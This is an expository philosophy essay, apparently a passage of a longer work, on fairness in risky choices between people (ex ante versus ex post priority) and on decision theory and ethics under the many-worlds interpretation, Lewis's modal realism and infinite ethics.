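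Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve support the ex post side with a similar case. Two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind without treatment, and a stranger, Teresa, can give them one of two medicines. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, at a utility of 0.8. The second would leave one child, at random, with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), which gives each child a higher expected utility of 0.825. But if Teresa knew which child would do badly, she would think the harm to him more important than the extra benefit to the other, and would choose the first medicine. She knows she would do so whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now, because they think it is irrational to choose an option when you already know that full information would make you prefer the other.

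Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this to a 2009 recommendation by an American task force against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that screening had a slightly negative expected value for each woman, though it would have greatly helped those with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should give extra weight to the women who end up worst off. But they accept that a doctor acting for one patient shouldn't advise her to have a test that is bad for her on average.

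Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, defends the opposite view, that we should do what is expectedly best for everybody. He argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts can add up to an act that affects a group. Suppose the planner gives Ann a gamble that yields 100 on heads and 0 on tails, instead of 40 for certain. That seems fine if only Ann is involved, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that their principle allows such gambles. It seems equally fine to give Bob a gamble on the same coin that yields 100 on tails. But together the two gambles are the one that the ex post planner refuses.

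She can reply that the two gambles together make it certain that somebody ends up with nothing, which neither does alone. This is a real difference, but it means that whether she may do what is best for Ann depends on which side of the coin Bob has.

### What if they win or lose together?

The square-root rule can also override people's shared attitude to risk even when doing so doesn't reduce inequality. Suppose both people bet on heads, so both get 100 or both get 0. They end up equal either way, and both want the gamble. But the expected sum of square roots is still (20 + 0)/2 = 10, so the rule favours 40 each.

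Fleurbaey avoids this by first converting each outcome into an equal one. The question is what level of well-being, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. With square roots and two people, this level is

((√u₁ + √u₂) / 2)²

which gives 25 when one person has 100 and the other has 0. The planner then averages these levels over the possible outcomes.

| | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equal level |
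|---|---|---|
| Opposite results | 10 | 25 |
| Two separate coins | 10 | 37.5 |
| Same result for both | 10 | 50 |
| 40 each for certain | 12.6 | 40 |

By this measure, the planner accepts the gamble when the two people win or lose together and refuses it when one is certain to lose, which seems right. But she can't easily judge what to do for one group without considering everyone else. For example, whether a gamble is worth taking for people alive now may depend on how well off the dead were, which is hard to accept.

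A planner who looks only at people's prospects, an ex ante planner, has a worse problem. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help people at high latitudes and harm those near the equator, or do the reverse. Either result would be so unequal that it would be much worse than no change. But if nobody's expected well-being falls, the ex ante planner must call the change harmless, even though she knows she will think it a catastrophe once she sees the result.

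### Victims nobody can name

A person's prospects also depend on how we describe them. Ann has a 50% chance of getting 100, but "the person who will lose the toss" has no chance of getting anything and would be better off with 40. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is incomplete for this reason.

A related worry concerns people whom the decision-maker knows only as statistics. In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, Hare (2012) asks whether someone who doesn't give to charity can take comfort in thinking that nobody is worse off as a result. Suppose a donation would lower the risk of a fatal disease from 2% to 1% for each of 1,000 people. Without it, about twenty of them die. Each of the twenty might have died even with the donation, so by Lewis's standard it may not be true of any of them that the donation would have saved him.

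This is a weak excuse for the donor. Ex ante, refusing to give doubles the risk for each of 1,000 people, and ex post it leads to about ten more deaths on average, whoever dies. The excuse works only if an act must make some particular person's final outcome worse to be wrong.

The two kinds of judgement can still disagree about whom to help. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, a 2012 article, notes that people often give more to rescue one identified victim than to save more statistical ones. After a child called Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas in 1987, her family received $700,000 in donations. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or introduce safety measures that lower the risk of death for each of 1,000 others from 0.3% to 0.1%, saving two lives on average. Someone who gives priority to people with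 the worst prospects might rescue the trapped miner. Someone who gives priority to those who end up worst off should choose the safety measures, because the miners who would die without them would end up as badly off as he would, even though nobody can name them yet.

### What averaging leaves out

To average over possible worlds, we first give each world a value. If that value depends only on who has what in that world, it leaves out whether the person who lost could have won. We can include this without contradiction by letting a world's value also depend on the chances people had. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve show that their principle still works if we do. The planner then compares "40 each" with "100 and 0, where the loser had an equal chance of 100". On Fleurbaey's scale, the first is worth 40 and the second is worth 25 before counting the fairness of the chance. She should therefore toss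 the coin if that fairness is worth more than 15, and her answer is the same before and after the coin lands.

The conflict over equality is harder to remove. Harsanyi's theorem shows that a planner who satisfies the axioms of expected utility and follows everyone's expected well-being can't also care how equally well-being is shared. If she cares about equality, she must sometimes either refuse a gamble that everyone wants or accept one even though she thinks every possible result is worse than the alternative. Refusing seems less bad. The people who want the gamble don't know which of them will lose, but she already knows that she would regret it whoever lost.

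## A quantum measurement in which every outcome occurs

If the hospital had held its lottery with a quantum measurement instead of a coin, Ann and Bob might both have got the kidney, each in a different branch of the world. That is what would happen according to the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. So far, an act's expected value has been an average over possible outcomes, only one of which will occur. If Everett was right, all the outcomes of a measurement occur, and it is unclear what the average means.

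Suppose a laboratory offers Nora a bet on the spin of a particle, which always turns out to be "up" or "down" when someone measures it. She gains 10 units of value for up and loses 50 for down. The laboratory has prepared the particle so that up has a probability of 0.9. On the ordinary view, the measurement has one result and the bet has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

Declining is worth 0, so she should accept.

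### Branches and weights

Before the measurement, quantum mechanics describes the particle as a combination of up and down. Each part has a number called an amplitude, here about 0.95 for up and 0.32 for down. Under the Born rule, the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's size, which is 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. In the textbook account, measuring the particle makes the combination collapse at random into one of its parts.

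Everett left out the collapse. Without it, the combination spreads to the measuring device and to Nora, so the world comes to have one part where she has won and another where she has lost. Air molecules and light carry away traces of the result, and the two parts soon stop having any noticeable effect on each other, a process called decoherence. Each part then develops like an ordinary world, with a Nora who remembers taking the bet and sees a single result.

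These parts are the branches. A branch's weight is the square of its amplitude's size, so the winning branch has a weight of 0.9 and the losing branch 0.1. If a branch divides further, the weights of the new branches add up to its own. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) notes that branch weights are used as probabilities in ordinary quantum predictions. Whether this use is justified is still disputed. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) calls many-worlds a coherent framework but lists justifying the Born rule among its unsolved problems.

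### An average over things that all happen

Nora may know everything relevant before the measurement, including that one of her successors will gain 10 and another will lose 50. The philosopher Simon Saunders argued that she should still feel uncertain about which of them she will become, since she can't expect to see both results at once. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, replies that Nora has nothing to be uncertain about, because she is related to both successors in the way that anyone is related to their future self. After the measurement, each successor will be uncertain about which branch she is in until she looks at the device, but Nora has to choose before the measurement.

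Greaves suggests that probabilities can instead measure how much a rational person cares about each of her successors. The figure of 4 is then a sum over people who will all exist, with the winner counting for nine times as much as the loser. This makes sense of the average, but the weights now need a defence. Both successors are equally real, so Nora might think that she should care about them equally. The bet would then be worth

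(10 − 50) / 2 = −20

and she should decline.

### Why counting branches doesn't work

Suppose the winning Nora measures a second particle, with two possible results and nothing at stake. She has now won in two branches and lost in one, so equal counting gives the bet a value of (10 + 10 − 50)/3 = −10. If the second measurement has nine possible results, the value is (9 × 10 − 50)/10 = 4, so under equal counting a measurement with nothing at stake can turn a bad bet into a good one.

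Wallace (2009) uses a similar example in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* to show that someone who counts branches will be in conflict with her later selves. When Nora is deciding about the bet, she cares a great deal whether she will make the second measurement, but the later Nora who has won is indifferent.

Nora can't solve the problem by counting more carefully, because there is no definite number of branches. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) points out that even defenders of the theory accept this. Greaves gives three reasons. Decoherence only roughly determines where one branch ends and another begins, and a slight change in how we draw the boundaries can greatly change the number. The level of detail used to distinguish branches is also arbitrary. And branching is usually continuous, since it often involves quantities like position that vary smoothly.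 *Many-Worlds and Schroedinger's First Quantum Theory* (2009) compares worlds to clouds, which can't be counted the way beans can. But the total weight of the branches in which Nora wins hardly depends on how we draw the boundaries or how much detail we use.

Counting also conflicts with experiments. Suppose Nora measures a hundred particles like the first one. There are 2^100 possible sequences of results, and if each occurs in one branch, fewer than one branch in a billion contains 80 or more ups. Yet these branches carry about 99.9% of the total weight. Real experiments give the frequencies that the weights predict. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) uses this kind of calculation against the many-worlds theory, arguing that nothing in it favours the weights over a simple count.

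Saunders has since defended a different kind of counting, which, according to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), gives equal probabilities to branches with equal amplitudes. Nora would have to divide the winning branch into nine parts of weight 0.1 before counting, and the bet would again be worth 4. This is the same value the weights give, so this kind of counting doesn't support treating the original two branches alike.

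### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational person who believes in many worlds has to use the weights. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) explains that he hoped to derive the Born rule from principles of choice that don't mention probability, so that physicists would not have to add the rule to the theory. Wallace turned the argument into a formal proof.

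The argument starts with a case in which up and down each have a weight of 0.5. One bet gives Nora a prize for up and nothing for down, and another does the reverse. After either bet, both of her successors could destroy every record of the spin, leaving only the prize or its absence. Both bets would then leave the world in the same physical state, with a prize in one branch of weight 0.5 and no prize in the other. Nora can therefore have no reason to prefer one bet to the other, so she must care equally about up and down.

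Now take the original bet. The winning Nora could make an idle measurement with nine equally weighted results. She wouldn't mind doing so, and the Nora who is deciding shouldn't mind either. There would then be ten branches of weight 0.1, nine with a gain of 10 and one with a loss of 50. By the reasoning about equal weights, all ten matter equally, so the bet is worth

(9 × 10 − 50) / 10 = 4

Wallace extends this to other weights and constructs a scale of utility much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. The main assumptions about Nora's preferences are:

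- Ordering: she can rank all the acts open to her, without going in a circle.
- Consistency over time: if each of her later selves would prefer one way of continuing, she prefers it now.
- Branching indifference: she doesn't mind extra branching that leaves everyone's rewards the same.
- State supervenience: she cares only about the physical states that acts produce, however anyone describes the acts.
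- Continuity: a sufficiently small change to two acts never reverses her preference between them.

Wallace defends branching indifference by pointing out that branching happens constantly and everywhere, so nobody could act on a concern for the number of branches. He defends consistency over time by arguing that someone in constant conflict with her later selves couldn't carry out any plan.

If the proof succeeds, the link between the weights and rational choice in many-worlds follows from the axioms. Ordinary decision theory does not establish such a link. Its usual axioms allow someone to be 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads. Lewis's Principal Principle rules this out, but philosophers have to assume it.

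### Why should a lighter branch matter less?

Price argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that the many-worlds interpretation removes the usual reason for discounting unlikely harms. In a single world, Nora can give less weight to the version of herself who loses 50 because that person probably won't exist, but if every outcome occurs, that person will certainly exist.

Price imagines losing a leg to a shark. A clinic offers to grow him a new one, and he is willing to accept a small risk that the operation will go wrong. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without it. He is now much less willing to go ahead, and hearing that the copy is in a branch of very low weight doesn't seem to help. He concludes that choosing between bets is like dividing goods among several people, where small gains for some may not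 justify a great loss for another.

Wallace replies that Nora can take this into account by giving bad outcomes a lower utility. If she counts the loss as −100, the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she can refuse it while still using the weights. She breaks the axioms only if she refuses to accept serious suffering in any branch, however small its weight. This reply accommodates much of Price's concern, but it doesn't explain why a person in a branch with less weight should count for less.

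Greaves doubts that anyone can prove that Nora should care about her successors in proportion to their weight. The earlier version of the proof that she discusses assumes that Nora doesn't care how the laboratory measures the particle, as long as the state and the payoffs are the same. This is less obvious if all her successors are real, because some methods produce more branching than others. Greaves therefore treats caring in proportion to weight as close to a basic principle, like caring about one's own future. We can't prove to someone that she should care about the person she will be next year, but we don't think less of prudence for that. The philosopher David Papineau added that acting on ordinary probability is no better justified. A gambler wants to win, not to have had a high chance of winning, and there is no agreed explanation of why she should act on the chances.

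Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, describes several other policies that a person could follow consistently. They give different advice about Nora's bet:

| Nora judges the bet by | Bet | Declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weighted average | 4 | 0 | Accept |
| Her worst-off successor | −50 | 0 | Decline |
| Her best-off successor | 10 | 0 | Accept |
| Her median successor, by weight | 10 | 0 | Accept |

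Kent thinks it is dogmatic to call all but the first irrational. He also argues that weights can exist without mattering. Imagine that advanced beings are simulating Nora's world. Whenever she presses a button, they delete the world and start two new ones, with 0.9 written in the sky of one and 0.1 in the sky of the other. These numbers add up just as branch weights do, but they give her no reason to care more about one successor than the other.

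The weighted average can also depend on branches that nobody can analyse. A branch with a weight of 10^−25 and a value of −10^30 would lower the value of a bet by 100,000. The median rule ignores such branches, but Kent concedes that the rule has trouble with repeated risks. Suppose someone offers Nora money for each second she stands in a radiation beam, which has a 0.1% chance per second of killing her. Her median successor survives any single second with the money, so she would accept if asked one second at a time. But she would refuse to commit to an hour in advance, because her median successor would be dead after about 12 minutes.

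Kent also objects that consistency over time isn't always rational. Someone might like the idea that one of her successors will be a king and another a beggar, even though she knows the beggar will try to become a king. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) instead attacks branching indifference, arguing that the number of branches may matter even if people can't keep track of it, and that giving up on counting is not in itself a reason to use the weights.

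The proof therefore seems to show that using the weights is the only policy that meets a demanding standard of consistency, but not that everyone who rejects the standard is irrational. There is also a more practical reason to use the weights to predict what one will see. The evidence for quantum mechanics consists largely of frequencies that match the weights, so someone who thinks the weights mean nothing has lost much of her reason to believe in the branches. As Kent points out, whether the weights also measure how much each person's welfare matters is a further question.

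### Does value grow as worlds multiply?

*Ethics in Many Worlds*, a forum post, argues that a consequentialist who adds up the good in every branch should care far more about later events than earlier ones. Suppose for simplicity that each branch splits in two once a day. After ten days, one branch has become 1,024. If Nora can give her partner five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days, the later visit produces 2,048 hours of pleasure and the earlier one only five. Half an hour at the dentist in ten days would add up to 512 hours of discomfort, so it would be better to spend a whole day there now.

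She doesn't even need to be confident that many-worlds is true. If her credence in this kind of branching is only 1%, the later visit has an expected value of

0.01 × 2,048 + 0.99 × 2 ≈ 22 hours

which is still more than five. If she were certain of it, she would put off every pleasure for another day as long as the delay cost less than half of it, and she might never enjoy any of them.

Weighting removes this result. After ten days, each of the 1,024 branches has a weight of 1/1,024, so the later visit is worth

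1,024 × (1/1,024) × 2 = 2 hours

and she should book the visit for today.

The post expresses uncertainty about whether welfare can be diluted like this. As the physicist Lev Vaidman observed, people don't feel the weight of their own branch. A headache hurts just as much in a light branch as in a heavy one. Nora's branch today is far lighter than yesterday's, but it would be odd if her headaches mattered less as a result.

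One commenter suggests treating the weight as a way of counting experiences, not as a property of them. A utilitarian multiplies the value of an experience by the number of people who have it, but doesn't think it feels stronger when more people have it. If weights work the same way, a headache that all of Nora's successors have today matters as much as the same headache did yesterday, because their weights add up to hers. Her choices also affect only the future of her own branch, so that branch's weight multiplies the value of all her options equally and doesn't change their ranking. The physics is compatible with other ways of counting, but a consequentialist who wants to count every sufferer equally, whatever the branch, has no definite number of sufferers to add up.

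### Extra caution

If many-worlds is true, an operation with a 0.1% chance of killing a patient will certainly kill her in some branches. Vinding (2018), in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, argues against treating such certainty as a reason for extreme caution, because extreme caution ignores the suffering that comes from doing nothing. If the patient would die without the operation in branches with a total weight of 1%, refusing it makes the total weight of the branches in which she dies ten times as large. Vinding adds that the argument for caution would apply equally to other theories with many universes, such as those in which cosmic inflation produces them.

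Many-worlds could still change how someone judges a bet if they care about how good and bad outcomes are distributed. In a single world, Nora's bet gives one person one result. If both results occur, one of her successors is certain to do badly, just as either Ann or Bob is certain to lose when they bet on opposite sides of a coin. A planner who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off might therefore refuse bets under many-worlds that she would accept in a single world.

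Other values have the opposite effect, so many-worlds doesn't make caution more reasonable in general. Price suggests that a believer in many worlds might buy more lottery tickets, because most of her successors would lose only a little and one would be certain to win the jackpot. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive somewhere would be less afraid of a war that ended it in half the branches, by weight, than of a 50% risk of extinction in a single world.

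### If everything happens anyway

Even if every outcome occurs somewhere, what people do can still matter, because it can change the total weight of the branches in which each outcome occurs. Suppose a driver will crash in some branches whether she drives slowly or fast, but those branches have a total weight of 0.001 if she drives slowly and 0.01 if she drives fast. If a crash has a value of −1,000, the average value is −1 for driving slowly and −10 for driving fast.

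The reply depends on the weights. Price describes a view on which every outcome with any weight deserves equal attention. Both ways of driving lead to the same two outcomes, so on that view the driver has no reason to slow down. Hardly anyone could live by this, which is a further reason to think that weights matter morally.

Price also asks how anyone can choose between two acts if some of her successors will always fail to do what she decided. But her decision still affects the total weight of the branches in which she drives slowly, just as the scores that Drescher's agent gave to fruit and falling affected whether it went over the cliff. If she has good reasons to slow down and responds to them, she will slow down in branches with nearly all the weight. *Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* similarly argues that many-worlds should not change our decisions and should change,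 at most, how we feel about events.

### David Lewis's real possible worlds

Another theory of many worlds comes from philosophy instead of physics, and weights cannot help with it because its worlds have none. Philosophers can use Lewis's account of what would have happened without believing that other possible worlds exist, but Lewis believed that they do. On his view, modal realism, every way a world could be is a way that some world is. Other worlds are as real as ours, but they are completely separate from it in space and time. They don't branch from a shared past, and nothing in one can affect another.

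In 1974, the philosopher Robert Adams asked what would be wrong with bringing about an evil if it would occur in some other world anyway. Suppose Nora can save a drowning child. In some worlds, someone just like her saves a child just like this one, and in others the child drowns. The full set of worlds is the same whatever she does, so no act can change the total good across them. A consequentialist who tries to increase that total has no reason to save anyone.

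Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that we have no moral duty to increase that total. People care about themselves, those close to them and the others who share their world, and he saw nothing wrong with this. If Nora lets the child drown, this child dies because of her, and the survival of a similar child in another world is no comfort. He accepted that his theory would undermine an ethics that aims at the good of all worlds together, but thought only philosophers had ever believed in one.

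This is a good reply for most people, but a strict utilitarian can't easily accept it, since she usually denies that distance makes anyone's welfare less important. She can answer that an act's consequences are what it brings about, and that Nora brings about nothing in other worlds. On that view, the child's rescue is still better than her death, even though total welfare across worlds stays fixed.

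### When the total is infinite

A similar problem can arise within a single world. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers a universe with infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy people, which he thought recent cosmology made likely. Adding or removing a finite amount of good leaves an infinite amount unchanged, and subtracting infinite bad from infinite good gives no definite answer. Neither causing a genocide nor preventing one would then change the total.

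Branch weights don't prevent this. They add up to 1, so they keep the weighted total finite if there is a limit to how good or bad a branch can be. But a single branch may contain infinitely many people if space goes on for ever. (If the values of branches have no limit, the sum can also diverge like the expected prize in the St Petersburg game.)

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing worlds place by place instead of by their totals. Suppose someone will live for ever, with one of these levels of well-being each day:

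| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | And so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3, 2, … |
| Second life | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4, 0, … |
| First life's lead so far | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1, 3, … |

Both totals are infinite, but the first life is ahead from the fourth day onwards and its lead keeps growing. It therefore seems better.

The verdict depends on the order of the days. If we take three odd days for every even one, the first life loses 1 + 1 + 1 and gains 2 in each group of four, so it falls further and further behind. The second life now comes out better, although every day is still counted eventually. Days have a natural order, so this may not matter for a single life. But if each number stands for a different person's whole life, it is hard to see why any one order should be the right one.

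In a talk on infinite ethics, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that even this method fails in a chaotic universe. Saving five people instead of one gives an early lead of four lives. After that, the two futures differ unpredictably, so the lead rises and falls at random. On his model, it will return to zero infinitely many times, so neither future stays ahead permanently. He proposes comparing how far and for how long the lead is above zero with how far and for how long it is below. This makes the two futures comparable again, and saving five is better in expectation, though nobody knows which future will turn out better.

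The drawback is that the value of a world depends partly on where and when good things happen, even if the same people have equally good lives. Wilkinson agrees that place and time seem morally irrelevant, but thinks it would be worse to have no reason to save five people instead of one. Michelle Hutchinson, who responded to the talk, suggested acting as if the universe were finite, because we don't know that it is infinite and our choices clearly make a difference if it isn't. That would give sensible advice without a new way of comparing worlds. But it ignores a possibility that may well be true, and someone who averages over all possible worlds can't leave any out.
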